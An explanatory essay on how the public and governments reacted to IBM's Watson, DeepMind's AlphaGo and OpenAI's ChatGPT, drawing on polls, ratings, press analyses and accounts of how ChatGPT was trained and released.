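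But people could hear about the win without changing their minds about AI. In Marist Poll's *Time Machine*, Tommy Rogers cites the Pew poll as a sign that awareness of AI grew rapidly in 2011. He adds the 22% to the 35% and concludes that more than half of Americans "had heard about AI and started to pay attention." A single poll can't show growth, though, and the question didn't mention AI, only "a computer named Watson that won the game show Jeopardy." Someone who read the headline and thought no differently about AI would count toward Rogers's majority. To detect a change in belief, Pew would have had to ask, for example, whether a computer can understand an ordinary question, once in January and again after the broadcasts.

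Television ratings also suggest that many people noticed Watson's win, most of them only in passing. Next TV's *Watson Wins 'Jeopardy!' and ratings* gives a national rating of 7.9 over the three days, or about 8% of American homes with a television. The rating fell to 6.5 on the day after Watson left and 5.7 the day after that. *'Jeopardy!' finds the right ratings answers with IBM's Watson and Ken Jennings*, a *Los Angeles Times* blog post (Collins, 2011), gives a higher average of 9.1, up from 7.0 a year earlier, but only for the cities where Nielsen measures viewing overnight. In Canada, more than two million people a day watched, according to the television writer at Brioux.tv (2011), who called the contest an infomercial. Since 57% of American adults had heard of the win and far fewer had seen it, most of those who had heard of it must have learned of it from a news item, an advertisement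 or a friend.

No study of search interest in Watson turned up, and the ambiguity of the name would make one hard to do.

Ogilvy & Mather, IBM's advertising agency, reported in an entry for the Cannes Lions (2011), an advertising award, that 70% of Americans were aware of the contest, 13 points more than Pew found, and that the coverage made a billion impressions in the United States. It also reported that 40% of those aware of the contest had come to see IBM more favorably and 1% less favorably. The agency is a poor source for these figures because it was competing for a prize, but it did judge success by what people thought of IBM. It mentioned people's fears about computers only to say that it had kept comparisons with HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, to a minimum.

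### Whether Watson understood anything

Searle, who had denied that Deep Blue played chess, responded to Watson's win in a *Wall Street Journal* article that Warthen quotes at length in *Just FYI*. He restated his 1980 thought experiment, the Chinese Room, in which he imagines himself locked in a room with boxes of Chinese symbols and an English rulebook for manipulating them. People pass in questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he returns answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any Chinese.

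The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out Searle's reasoning. If running the right program were enough to understand Chinese, then anything that ran it would understand Chinese. But Searle could run it by hand without understanding any Chinese, so running a program is not enough. Searle concluded that Watson, which ran a program, had not understood the questions, its own answers or the fact that it had won.

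One reply to Searle is that the man is only a component of the room, and perhaps the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese even though he does not. The philosopher David Cole attacked the intuition that such a system can't understand by supposing that each of his own neurons was conscious. Each neuron would find it absurd that their joint activity amounted to understanding English, and each would be wrong. Darwinian Conservatism complained that Searle takes it for granted that people think and machines can't, and pointed out that human contestants get confused too.

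Whether or not Searle is right, his argument applies to every possible program, so it doesn't depend on how well Watson played. He could have published the same article if Watson had answered every clue perfectly. Readers he persuaded learned nothing from it about what computers would soon be able to do, because that was not his subject.

Dreyfus, who had also dismissed Deep Blue, and his fellow philosopher Sean Kelly made an argument that did depend on what Watson got wrong. In *Watson Still Can't Think*, Kelly and Dreyfus (2011) conceded that its handling of puns and allusions was impressive and that its statistical methods were a big advance on the hand-written rules of earlier AI. They focused on its wrong answer of Toronto in the category "U.S. Cities". David Ferrucci, who led the IBM team, had explained that Watson learned in training not to take categories too literally. A clue in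 "U.S. Cities" might ask what Rochester, New York, grew up beside, and the answer, the Erie Canal, is not a city. Watson therefore treated a mismatch between category and answer as only mild evidence against the answer. A person sees at once that the mismatch doesn't matter for the Erie Canal but rules out Toronto. Kelly and Dreyfus concluded that past frequency is no guide to relevance, and that nothing can be relevant to a machine if nothing matters to it.

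This was a better argument for public debate than Searle's because later machines could prove it wrong, and to a large extent they have. Large language models also learn from statistical patterns in text, and they handle far subtler questions of relevance than whether Toronto is in the United States.

Specialists disagreed about how new Watson was. IEEE Spectrum's *IBM's Dr. Watson Will See You...Someday* says that AI experts called the win more extraordinary than Deep Blue's. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of the field, asked who would have thought it possible twenty years earlier. A blogger at The New Atlantis (2011) who had programmed AI systems professionally called Watson essentially a search engine with a little language processing on top, and listed its blunders. For example, when asked about the anatomical oddity of a gymnast who had won gold on the parallel bars, Watson answered "leg,"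 but the correct answer was that he was missing a leg. A reader objected that showing someone a page containing the answer is much easier than giving the answer. The blogger conceded that Watson was the finest display of existing methods so far, but thought IBM's biggest accomplishment was the idea of putting a computer on *Jeopardy!*

### From the quiz to the clinic

The day after the win, IBM advertised that it was already exploring uses for Watson in health care, finance, law and academia. Ferrucci had warned colleagues to be careful about such promises, according to The New York Times' *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson*. He told them that Watson was built to find word patterns and predict answers in one trivia game, and might fail a second-grade reading test. They listened politely, and he left the company the following year.

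IBM focused mainly on medicine. In February 2011 it was planning an assistant for physicians with Columbia University and the University of Maryland, and hoped to offer it in as little as 18 months. In September the health insurer WellPoint agreed to use Watson to help doctors with diagnoses and treatments. IBM set up a separate Watson Health unit in 2015 and spent $4 billion buying companies for it, according to Telecare Aware's *IBM Watson Health's stumble and possible fall*. By then the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas was working on a Watson-based system to advise on cancer treatment, but it abandoned the project by February 2017 after spending $62 million.

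Watson for Oncology, a cancer product that IBM did sell, relied less on Watson than its name implied. In 2017 reporters for the health news site STAT found that its advice came entirely from people who had told it how to treat patients with particular characteristics, and that it drew no insights of its own from patient data (*IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, Scientific American). By 2018, more than a dozen partners and clients had stopped or cut back their oncology work with Watson, according to the trade magazine MM+M. The health unit took in nearly $1 billion in revenue without making a profit. In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell its data and products to the investment firm Francisco Partners, reportedly for more than $1 billion. The deal did not include the core Watson technology (Ridley, 2022, *IBM to sell Watson health assets to private equity firm*).

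### Why the win faded

Most of the bad news about the Watson products came six years or more after the broadcasts, and few television viewers would have connected a canceled hospital project with a quiz show they half remembered. The failures can explain why Watson never got a second chance to impress people, but not why the win changed so little, if it did change little.

A better explanation is that a quiz looked like fast lookup. By 2011 people were used to typing questions into Google. Shortly before the broadcasts, Wolfram (2011), in *Jeopardy, IBM, and Wolfram|Alpha*, described feeding a random sample of old *Jeopardy!* clues into ordinary search engines. Google's first page of results contained the right answer 69% of the time, while the average human contestant gets 60% of answers right, according to figures quoted on the technology site Slashdot by destinyland in *Google Would Beat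 Bing At Jeopardy, Says Wolfram*. This comparison overstates Google's ability, because someone still has to pick the answer out of the page. When Wolfram simply took the title of the top result, it contained the answer only about 20% of the time. But viewers had no way to see the difference between finding the right page and understanding the question.

Watson's speed on the buzzer also gave skeptics a reason not to be impressed. It could press within 10 milliseconds of the signal, and in the second round it buzzed in first on 24 of 30 clues. Jennings remarked that the fastest thumb wins more games than the fastest brain, though both opponents said the advantage was not necessarily unfair.

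The AI effect may have worked especially quickly here, since many viewers had never considered recalling facts a sign of deep thought. This is plausible, but no poll tested it.

It is harder to judge how much it mattered that the public could not ask Watson their own questions. The closest they could get was a trivia game against it on the *New York Times* website, which a reader mentions in a comment on Wolfram's essay. With free access, people would quickly have found that Watson was better than a search engine at working out what a clue meant but useless at most other things. But nobody could try Deep Blue either, and half of Americans still recognized its name three years later. So a lack of access may help explain why neither machine changed many beliefs, but it can't explain why one would be forgotten and the other remembered.

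It isn't clear that Watson was forgotten. In May 2023 *The Atlantic* ran *America Forgot About IBM Watson. Is ChatGPT Next?* (Schwerin, 2023). Less than a year later, the same magazine's *The Demise of the "IBM Way"* (2024) said that if Millennials know anything about IBM, it's Watson. Neither article cites a survey. IBM evidently thought the name still had some value, since it chose watsonx for the AI platform it launched against ChatGPT in May 2023 (Fortune, 2023). People may have remembered Watson mainly as a *Jeopardy!* contestant. In *Watson in the world*, West, a creative director on IBM's later advertising, says that most people still thought of Watson as "that quiz show robot" even when hundreds of companies were using it.

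Unlike viewers, the hospitals and companies that worked with Watson could use it on problems they cared about, and many of them came to think less of it.

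## Did AlphaGo land harder in East Asia than in the West, and why?

AlphaGo's match in Seoul clearly made a bigger impression in South Korea than in Britain or the United States, judging by the amount of Korean newspaper coverage and the government's response. Deep Blue and Watson were American events, whereas AlphaGo came from London but played its most famous match in Seoul, and Go has its deepest following in East Asia. It is much less clear that the match changed Koreans' beliefs about AI more than other people's, since the only polls found on AlphaGo's wins surveyed British adults. China also doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West, because Chinese newspapers were more likely than American ones to present AlphaGo as unthreatening.

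### Five games in Seoul

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. In October 2015, before it played Lee Sedol, AlphaGo won all five formal games against the European champion, Fan Hui, although Fan won two of five informal ones, according to Kim (2017), in *알파고 사례 연구* (a case study of AlphaGo). DeepMind announced the result in January 2016. Fan was a second-dan professional, while Lee held the ninth dan, the highest rank, and had won 18 world titles. The win over Fan was therefore weak evidence that AlphaGo could beat Lee.

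AlphaGo played Lee Sedol five times from March 9 to 15, 2016, and won every game except the fourth. Its 37th move in the second game puzzled the professionals commentating for Korean audiences. One of them said that none of the world's 1,300 professionals would have played it, though the commentators eventually agreed that it was excellent. Google put the chance of a person choosing that move at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same odds for Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which led to his win.

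Kim collected remarks the commentators made during the games, and their reactions were mixed. During the first game, one called AlphaGo's strength uneven and not at all human. During the second, he called it "Al-sabeom," roughly "Master Al," and admitted that people could hardly follow its intentions. In the fourth, another commentator dismissed one of its moves as beginner's play. The Korea Baduk Association (baduk is the Korean name for Go) awarded the program an honorary ninth dan, a rank no machine had held before.

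### Why Go looked harder than chess

Kim cites the usual figures of about 35 possible moves per turn and 80 turns per game for chess, and about 250 moves and 150 turns for Go. The difference grows very quickly as a program looks further ahead. At Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second, examining every line six moves deep would take about nine seconds in chess and two weeks in Go.

Judging a position is also harder in Go than in chess. IBM's team could write a scoring formula for chess because a queen is worth more than a pawn almost wherever it stands. Go stones are all alike, and the value of each depends on the stones around it. In *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, Conn (2016) asked the AI researcher Stuart Russell why the win had surprised the field. He said researchers had expected a strong program to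 need to divide the board into parts, as people do, and then combine its judgments of the parts. Most experts thought this would take a new technique.

AlphaGo did not use a scoring formula like Deep Blue's. Its builders first trained a neural network, a program with many adjustable connections, on records of games between strong human players until it could predict 57% of their moves. They then had versions of this network play each other and adjusted it to favor the moves that led to wins. Using games it played against itself, they trained another network to estimate the chance of winning from any position, which served the same purpose as Deep Blue's formula. During a match, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, using the move-predicting network to choose which moves to examine and the position-judging network, along with quick, rough playouts to the end of the game, to evaluate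 them.

AlphaGo's win was harder to explain away than Deep Blue's in 1997, since nobody had told AlphaGo what a good position looks like. IBM's engineers had insisted that Deep Blue wasn't intelligent, but Google presented AlphaGo's methods as general and suggested that they could help with climate change and disease. Google also said that a machine with the full range of human abilities was still a long way off. AlphaGo could only play Go, so the stronger of the two arguments that had reassured people about Deep Blue still applied.

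Accounts of the match often say that it came a decade earlier than experts expected, but the evidence for this is weaker than its repetition suggests. Conn wrote a week after the match that, a few months before, most AI researchers would have said such a win was probably a decade away. Conn was describing a general mood and did not count forecasts. Minocher (2024), in *The technological drama of AI*, repeats the claim and cites the paper in which DeepMind presented AlphaGo in January 2016. DeepMind's researchers wrote that paper after AlphaGo had beaten Fan, when they had reason to stress how surprising the win was. The claim is plausible, because progress on Go programs had stalled for years and most experts were waiting for a new idea, but testing it properly would require forecasts that researchers made before October 2015.

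If AlphaGo did arrive a decade earlier than expected, the surprise came more in January 2016 than in March. By the time it played Lee Sedol in March, specialists knew that a program could beat a professional, and the open question was how much it had improved. Even so, Google says the 4–1 score surprised everyone, including its own team.

Some specialists then revised their views of AI in general, which few had done after Deep Blue. Because Russell saw nothing radically new in AlphaGo's design, he concluded that "the techniques may be more powerful than we thought." Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said that general AI might need fewer new breakthroughs than people had believed. Conn chose whom to interview, and people worried about AI's risks are likely to be over-represented. Still, Russell's reasoning is sound. If old methods solve a problem that a field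 expected to need a new one, the field has underestimated those methods and may have done so elsewhere.

### Who was watching

Most of the audience figures for the match come from Google, which had an interest in reporting large numbers. The company said that a Chinese hashtag meaning "Man vs. Machine Go Showdown" drew 200 million page views on the social network Sina Weibo and that tens of millions of people in China watched live streams. Sales of Go boards surged in Korea, and searches for Go rules and Go boards spiked in the United States.

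These signs of interest are poor evidence for comparing countries. Page views can count the same person more than once, and China's population is large enough to produce high totals even when only a small share of people are interested. If 50 million people in China watched a stream, that would be less than 4% of the population, while about 8% of American homes with a television had Watson's games on. The American spike in people looking up the rules of Go comes without a figure, and so few Americans look them up in an ordinary week that a modest number of curious people would produce a spike. People in Seoul who bought a board that month presumably wanted to play Go, not necessarily to learn about AI.

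Newspapers are a better guide to how long the interest lasted, at least in Korea. Soo-Sang Lee (2017), in *Analysis of Subject Category on Artificial Intelligence Discourse in Newspaper Articles*, searched the conservative *Chosun Ilbo* and the progressive *Hankyoreh* for "artificial intelligence" from January 2016 to June 2017. The search found 1,763 articles, of which 525 were really about AI. Lee then marked 1,210 passages in them and sorted the passages by subject:

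| Subject | Passages |
|---|---|
| Uses of AI, such as medicine and law | 305 |
| AlphaGo | 200 |
| Disputed questions, such as side effects and jobs | 188 |
| Companies | 180 |
| Industry, policy and education in an age of AI | 169 |
| Research | 87 |
| Other | 81 |

AlphaGo accounted for about one passage in six over a year and a half, and most of the rest concerned what AI would do to hospitals, schools and jobs. The newspapers published about 25 articles a month that were really about AI in 2016, and 37 a month in the first half of 2017. Their interest in AI outlasted the match, whereas *Jeopardy!* began losing its extra viewers the day after Watson left.

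But the count starts in January 2016, so it can't show how much coverage the match added. AlphaGo also returned to the news twice. Around New Year 2017 it played leading Korean, Chinese and Japanese professionals online under a false name and won 60 games in a row, and in May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the top-ranked player in the world, in all three games at Wuzhen. By then, "the fourth industrial revolution" had become a national slogan in Korea, which would have produced articles about AI even without Go.

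In the West, the match made the front page of the *New York Times*, but Fast and Horvitz's yearly counts are too coarse to show whether it had any further effect.

### What British respondents told the pollsters

Three days after the last game, YouGov (2016) told 5,018 British adults that a Google program had defeated the world champion at Go and asked whether they were more excited or afraid about the possibilities of AI. The answers split 31%, 32% and 37%, but no record was found of which share belongs to which answer, so the poll can't be used to show that Britons were mainly afraid or mainly excited. If the three answers were excited, afraid and some form of neither, the excited and the afraid were at most six points apart, and at least 31% chose neither.

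YouGov announced the result in the question, so the March poll does not show how many people had already heard of it. It also cannot show a change, because it measured an attitude, while YouGov's earlier poll measured a belief about AI's capabilities. On January 28, just after the news of Fan's defeat, YouGov asked 4,389 British adults whether computers would become as intelligent as humans in the next 100 years. The four answers drew 27%, 27%, 28% and 18%, according to YouGov (2016), again without a reliable match between shares and answers. Repeating the January question in March would have measured what people thought AI could do before and after the event, a comparison that is missing for every milestone before ChatGPT.

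Another British poll from that month almost certainly wasn't a reaction to AlphaGo, although Conn presented the poll and the match as the two big AI stories of the same week. The British Science Association announced that 36% of the public saw the development of AI as a threat to the long-term survival of humanity and that 60% expected it to cost jobs. Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016) is dated March 11, when AlphaGo had won two games and Lee Sedol could still win the match. YouGov had collected more than 2,000 responses for the survey by then, probably before the first game.

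The British Science Association's results are therefore better evidence of what people thought before the match, when many were already worried. People also objected to some uses of AI far more than to others. Robohub's *Survey shows public attitude towards robotics generally positive, but evokes mixed feelings* (2016) reports that 62% would not trust robots to fly commercial aircraft, while 70% wanted them to monitor crops. Michael Szollosy, the researcher who wrote the article, compared the poll with European surveys in which 70% viewed robots positively in 2012 and 64% in 2014. He saw little change in attitudes and perhaps more anxiety about jobs, but warned that the comparison was very rough.

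The nearest Korean equivalent is a Korea Employment Information Service survey of 1,006 workers in 23 occupations, published in October 2016. Of these workers, 44.7% expected AI and other advanced technology to reduce the number of jobs in their own line of work, 42.3% expected no change and 13% expected more jobs. The gap between this 44.7% and the British 60% doesn't show that Koreans were calmer than Britons, because the British Science Association asked about jobs in general. Neither survey shows what effect the match had on opinion.

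### A rival or a partner

Deep Blue's match was presented as a story of one man defending humanity, and there is some disagreement about how far that had changed by AlphaGo's match in 2016. *Deep new* (Bory, 2019) compares newspapers, broadcasts, books and documentaries about the two matches. In Bory's account, IBM and the broadcasters presented Deep Blue as an obscure, humanlike opponent in a struggle with humankind, while DeepMind and the media presented AlphaGo as transparent and un-humanlike, and its match with Lee Sedol as cooperative and fruitful. Bory thinks such stories, built on beauty and trust, affect how readily people accept AI in everyday life.

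Minocher objects that much of the coverage was still about man against machine and that AlphaGo was hardly transparent, since Go players had no access to it. Minocher seems right about the coverage, but Google did tell a story of cooperation, writing that "AlphaGo is really a human achievement" and that Lee Sedol and the DeepMind team had pushed each other toward new ideas. The same article reports that a Weibo hashtag about the man-against-machine showdown drew 200 million page views. Google had moved away from that framing more than its audience had.

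The most direct evidence on how Koreans experienced the match supports the same conclusion. In *Us vs. Them*, Oh and colleagues (2017) interviewed 22 people, who tended to speak of AlphaGo as an "other" comparable to a human and dreaded that it might come back as a threat to their existence. The interviews can show that some people reacted this way, but not how many did, and the study included no interviews from another country for comparison. Conn mentions news reports that many South Koreans feared AI more after the match, but this is weaker evidence still.

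Chinese newspapers were less alarmed than American ones, possibly because Chinese and American journalists understand Go differently. This is awkward for the idea that a culture steeped in Go would feel the defeat as a threat. (In March 2016, of course, the beaten champion was not Chinese.)

### Korea's trillion won

The South Korean government acted quickly. The World Bank's *What is Korea's Strategy to Manage the Implications of Artificial Intelligence?* describes Lee Sedol's defeat as a shock to the Korean public and says the science ministry responded to the surge in attention by drawing up a development strategy for the AI industry. The ministry promised a broader plan for society later in the year. The minister presented the strategy at a meeting with companies in the presidential office. According to the newspaper articles that Soo-Sang Lee collected, the government planned to spend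 1 trillion won (about $830 million at the exchange rate the newspapers used) over five years on a research institute and pilot projects.

Some Korean commentators compared the country's reaction to the "Sputnik shock" of 1957, when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite and Americans who had taken their technical lead for granted found themselves behind. The comparison fits in one respect. Korea prided itself on its information technology, and the newspapers complained that in AI it stood on the margins. They listed the $3 billion that the United States was putting into its BRAIN Initiative over ten years and the €1 billion that Europe was putting into its Human Brain Project, and set them against the 107 billion won that Korea was spending on a program called Exobrain. (The American and European projects study the brain, so this was never a comparison of like with like.)

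Korean researchers were already developing Exobrain, a language system much like IBM's Watson, with public money before the match in March 2016, so the match did not introduce the government to AI. According to Lee's summary of the coverage, the government was using the excitement around the match to promote an AI industry. On that reading, the public's attention made a larger budget easy to announce more than it changed officials' minds. Without the ministry's internal papers, it is hard to tell whether the match changed their minds, but AlphaGo would be a cause of the trillion won in either case.

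People have made the Sputnik claim even more often about China. Its government published a national AI plan in July 2017, two months after Ke Jie's defeat, with the aim of leading the world by 2030. The timing is suggestive, but it is nearly all the evidence for the claim. The match at Wuzhen is unlikely to have prompted the plan, because two months is very little time to write one. Lee Sedol's defeat left enough time, but so did many other developments, and China had already named AI as a priority in its "Internet Plus" program of 2015. Supporting the claim would require accounts from officials involved in the plan of what prompted it. The Korean case is better documented, because the strategy followed the match closely and observers at the time tied it to the public's reaction.

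Britain responded as well, but without funding on the scale of South Korea's trillion won. The House of Commons inquiry into robotics and AI began on March 22, a week after the last game, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2016). A week is a short time to conceive an inquiry, so the date alone doesn't show that AlphaGo prompted it. But Donnelly (2016), writing to the committee's chair for the Royal Society's working group on machine learning, thought the recent attention to AI was "no doubt stimulated in part by the success of AlphaGo."

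### Whose game it was

The difference between Korea and the West has more specific explanations than culture in general. The match took place in Seoul and a national celebrity lost it, which probably explains most of the attention, as it would if a computer had beaten a country's best footballer at home. The worry about falling behind in technology better explains the funding for a research institute, because admiring a Go player doesn't by itself lead a country to fund one.

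Knowledge of the game may explain how convincing the demonstration was, which neither of these does. Kim treats the match as an extended version of Turing's test, in which the spectators judged the program by comparing its moves with what a person would have played, rather than by asking questions. Spectators who knew Go could see for themselves that the 37th move was strange and then, as the game developed, that it was good. Those who didn't know Go had to trust a commentator. If so, the game gave a viewer in Seoul far richer evidence than a viewer in London, even if both watched all of it. No experiment has tested this, though it would be easy to show the game to players and non-players and ask both what they now think AI can do.

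Some evidence from Western players suggests that AlphaGo had a greater effect in East Asia because more people there played Go. Minocher studied more than 800 posts that Go players wrote between 2016 and 2020 on an online forum whose users were mostly North American. None of them could use AlphaGo, but they spent years arguing about it and working out what it meant for their game, and they helped build an alternative called Leela Zero. AlphaGo had a strong effect on Western Go players too, but there were far fewer of them than in East Asia.

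## Why did ChatGPT reach the public when GPT-3 had not?

The public could watch Deep Blue, Watson and AlphaGo play but could not set them tasks. Some outsiders could later try GPT-3 for themselves, and almost anyone could try ChatGPT. OpenAI made both, and ChatGPT ran on an updated version of GPT-3, yet only ChatGPT became widely known. Pew has surveyed Americans about ChatGPT repeatedly, starting within four months of its release, but the best evidence on GPT-3's reception comes from tweets, search data and people's recollections.

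### A text predictor for approved developers

A user gives GPT-3 the beginning of a text, called a prompt, and the model continues it. A well-chosen prompt can get the model to do other tasks. For example, if a prompt contains a dozen English sentences, each followed by its French translation, and then one more English sentence, the most likely continuation is the French translation of that last sentence.

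Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested how well GPT-3 could do tasks when given an instruction and usually 10 to 100 worked examples, with no further training. The model had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. On a set of trivia questions, it got 64.3% right from the instruction alone and 71.2% with examples, at least matching specially trained systems that also could not look anything up. People had difficulty telling its news articles from those by human writers. It did badly on other tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

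Hardly anyone could check GPT-3's results at first. On June 11, 2020, OpenAI (2020) opened the model to selected customers through an application programming interface (API), which lets a developer's program send text to the model and get text back. Developers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed what they built before it could go live. The company was especially wary of open-ended applications that would let people generate large amounts of text from any prompt. ChatGPT, which later made OpenAI famous, is close to that kind of application.

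Developers were keen to use GPT-3. In September 2020, when it licensed the model to Microsoft, OpenAI (2020) said it had received tens of thousands of requests for access. By the following March, more than 300 apps were using GPT-3, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021). One summarized customer feedback for companies, another answered questions typed into a search box, and a third supplied dialogue for a character from a virtual-reality film. Many people who read such text probably didn't know that GPT-3 had written it.

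In November 2021, OpenAI ended the waiting list for GPT-3, so developers in supported countries could sign up and start immediately (OpenAI, 2021). The waiting list therefore did not keep people from trying GPT-3 in the year before ChatGPT.

### Who noticed GPT-3

Programmers with early access to GPT-3 reacted first. In the summer of 2020 they showed off business memos, blog posts, tweets and computer code that the model had written, according to *Generation Text*, an article from the online-course company DeepLearning.AI.

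Journalists also covered GPT-3, but they often returned to an older story. In *Elon Musk-backed OpenAI to release text tool it called dangerous*, Hern (2020) reported in the *Guardian* that OpenAI was renting out a tool it had once thought too dangerous to release, though that warning had concerned GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor. A headline in *MIT Technology Review* called GPT-3 "shockingly good—and completely mindless."

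Philosophers began writing about GPT-3 within weeks. In *Philosophers On GPT-3*, Zimmermann (2020) introduced nine philosophers' short essays, including her own, for the philosophy blog Daily Nous. She wrote that some people in the technology industry hoped or feared that GPT-3 was a step toward AI with the full range of human abilities, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, thought the excitement had gone too far.

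Zimmermann also wrote that GPT-3 was "galvanizing public debate." The editor of Daily Nous later recalled that most of the blog's readers had not heard of GPT-3 at the time and had no idea what a large language model was. Both can be right if "public debate" means debate among people who follow technology closely. The editor was relying on memory, not a survey, but if most readers of an academic philosophy blog had not heard of GPT-3, it's hard to believe that many other people had.

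Twitter and Google data support that guess. *Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) used a 10% random sample of tweets from May 2020 to April 2023 to count how many people each week used the hashtags #AI or #ArtificialIntelligence in English. The number stayed about level until December 2022 and then rose rapidly. Google searches for AI followed the same pattern in the United States and worldwide. The sample begins just before GPT-3 became available, so a lasting rise in general interest after its release should be visible. A brief rise might not be, especially in the Google data, where the peak after ChatGPT makes earlier changes look small.

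### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a newer family of models that finished training in early 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). These models were somewhat better than GPT-3, but the further training OpenAI gave them made more difference to users.

A program that continues text does not necessarily do what a person asks. If someone asks for five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, the model might continue with four more requests of the same kind, because the web contains such lists. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI dealt with this. OpenAI hired 40 contractors to write good answers to a range of prompts, and trained the model to imitate those answers. Contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to train a separate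 model to predict which answers people would prefer, then trained the language model to write answers that this second model scored higher.

The result was InstructGPT. Raters preferred its answers to those of a GPT-3 model the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given worked examples. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. Most of the raters had helped produce the training data, which might have biased them toward InstructGPT, but a group who had produced none of it preferred the model at about the same rate.

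To train ChatGPT, OpenAI mixed the InstructGPT data with dialogues that trainers wrote, playing both the user and the assistant. A user could now ask a vague question, read the answer and correct it. In its announcement, OpenAI compared how the two models responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT replied that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then offered to imagine the visit anyway.

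Finally, OpenAI made the model free to use through a chat window on a public website. A web page called the Playground had long let developers type a prompt and read the result, but it was part of a commercial service for building software.

| System | Available from | Trained to follow instructions | Trained specially on conversations | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | no | no | approved developers; from November 2021, any developer |
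| InstructGPT | January 2022 | yes | no | any developer |
| text-davinci-003 | November 28, 2022 | yes | no | any developer |
| ChatGPT | November 30, 2022 | yes | yes | anyone, free |

(In every row, "any" and "anyone" leave out countries where OpenAI did not offer its services.)

The people who built ChatGPT thought of it as old technology. Heaven (2023), in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, interviewed four of them about three months after the release. Jan Leike, who led the team working on getting models to do what users want, said that the same basic models had been available through the API for almost a year. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, said that the models' raw abilities on standard tests did not differ substantially, but that ChatGPT was more accessible and usable. The dates bear Leike out, since InstructGPT reached developers ten months before ChatGPT. (Heaven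 describes InstructGPT as a version of GPT-3.5, while Ouyang and colleagues built theirs on GPT-3, so "the same basic models" may be a little loose for the earliest versions.)

The text-davinci-003 model is an even closer match to ChatGPT. It belonged to the GPT-3.5 family and had also learned from human rankings. According to VentureBeat (2022), OpenAI released it to developers two days before ChatGPT came out.

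OpenAI did not expect ChatGPT to be a success. Greg Brockman says in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment* that he expected the public to be won over by GPT-4, which had finished training in August 2022, and saw ChatGPT partly as a way to get the servers ready for it. OpenAI had to pay the about 200 people who tested ChatGPT before its release. Roughly a tenth of an early test group used it every day, one of the developers told The Verge (2024), and two testers who ran their own companies talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day. Leike told Heaven that the team did not understand why ChatGPT had spread as it did.

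### How far ChatGPT spread, and how fast

Altman said that ChatGPT had a million users within five days. The best-known figure, 100 million monthly users by January 2023, is an estimate by analysts at the investment bank UBS, not a count by OpenAI. It soon circulated as fact, including in Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023).

Pew's figures suggest that ChatGPT's reach in its first few months was more modest. Between March 13 and 19, 2023, Pew asked 10,701 American adults how much they had heard about ChatGPT, and their answers were very close to those it had collected about Watson twelve years earlier.

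| What Pew asked about | Heard a lot | Heard a little | Heard nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson's win, February 2011 | 22% | 35% | 42% |
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | 18% | 39% | 42% |
| ChatGPT, February–March 2025 | 34% | 45% | 20% |

The first two rows show that about as many Americans had heard of ChatGPT, after one of the most talked-about product launches in years, as had heard of Watson's quiz show win. That makes it hard to argue that ChatGPT won the public over through publicity alone. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Pew asked about Watson by telephone, within days of the last broadcast, and about ChatGPT mainly online, fifteen weeks after its release.

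The difference came after the initial publicity. Nobody appears to have polled the public about Watson again, but there was little new to hear about the quiz once it was over, whereas people could still try ChatGPT. In March 2023, 14% of American adults had used it. According to Pew Research Center's *The share of Americans who say they use ChatGPT* (2026), the share was 18% later that year, 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026. The 14% comes from questions about use for work, learning or entertainment, and the 2026 question also covered other chatbots, but neither difference in wording could plausibly explain a tripling.

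ChatGPT reached educated people first. In March 2023 about eight in ten Americans with a postgraduate degree had heard of it, compared with 41% of those with a high school education or less. Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT* (2025) reports that two years later 52% of the first group and 18% of the second had used it. So had 58% of adults under 30 and 10% of those 65 and older. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that about half of American adults say they never use a chatbot, and six in ten of these non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason. But when they asked which technology first comes to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots and one in ten named robots or science fiction.

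ChatGPT drew far more attention on Twitter than GPT-3 from the start. Miyazaki and colleagues collected English tweets up to March 26, 2023, excluding retweets and tweets from accounts that looked automated. They found 1,751,065 tweets about ChatGPT from less than four months and 237,190 about GPT-3 from nearly three years, or roughly 15,000 a day against 230. The GPT-3 figure overstates the attention it drew before ChatGPT, since some of those tweets must date from after ChatGPT's release.

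Some of the surge was opportunism. Among tweets with an AI hashtag, cryptocurrency was the topic that grew most sharply in late 2022, and "memecoins" and "binance" (a cryptocurrency exchange) were among the words that distinguished later tweets from earlier ones. Miyazaki and colleagues compare this to hijacking a popular hashtag to sell something. But they also found interest beyond programmers. Lawyers, teachers and salespeople, like programmers, made up a larger share of the people tweeting about AI tools that generate text, images or code than of Twitter users in general.

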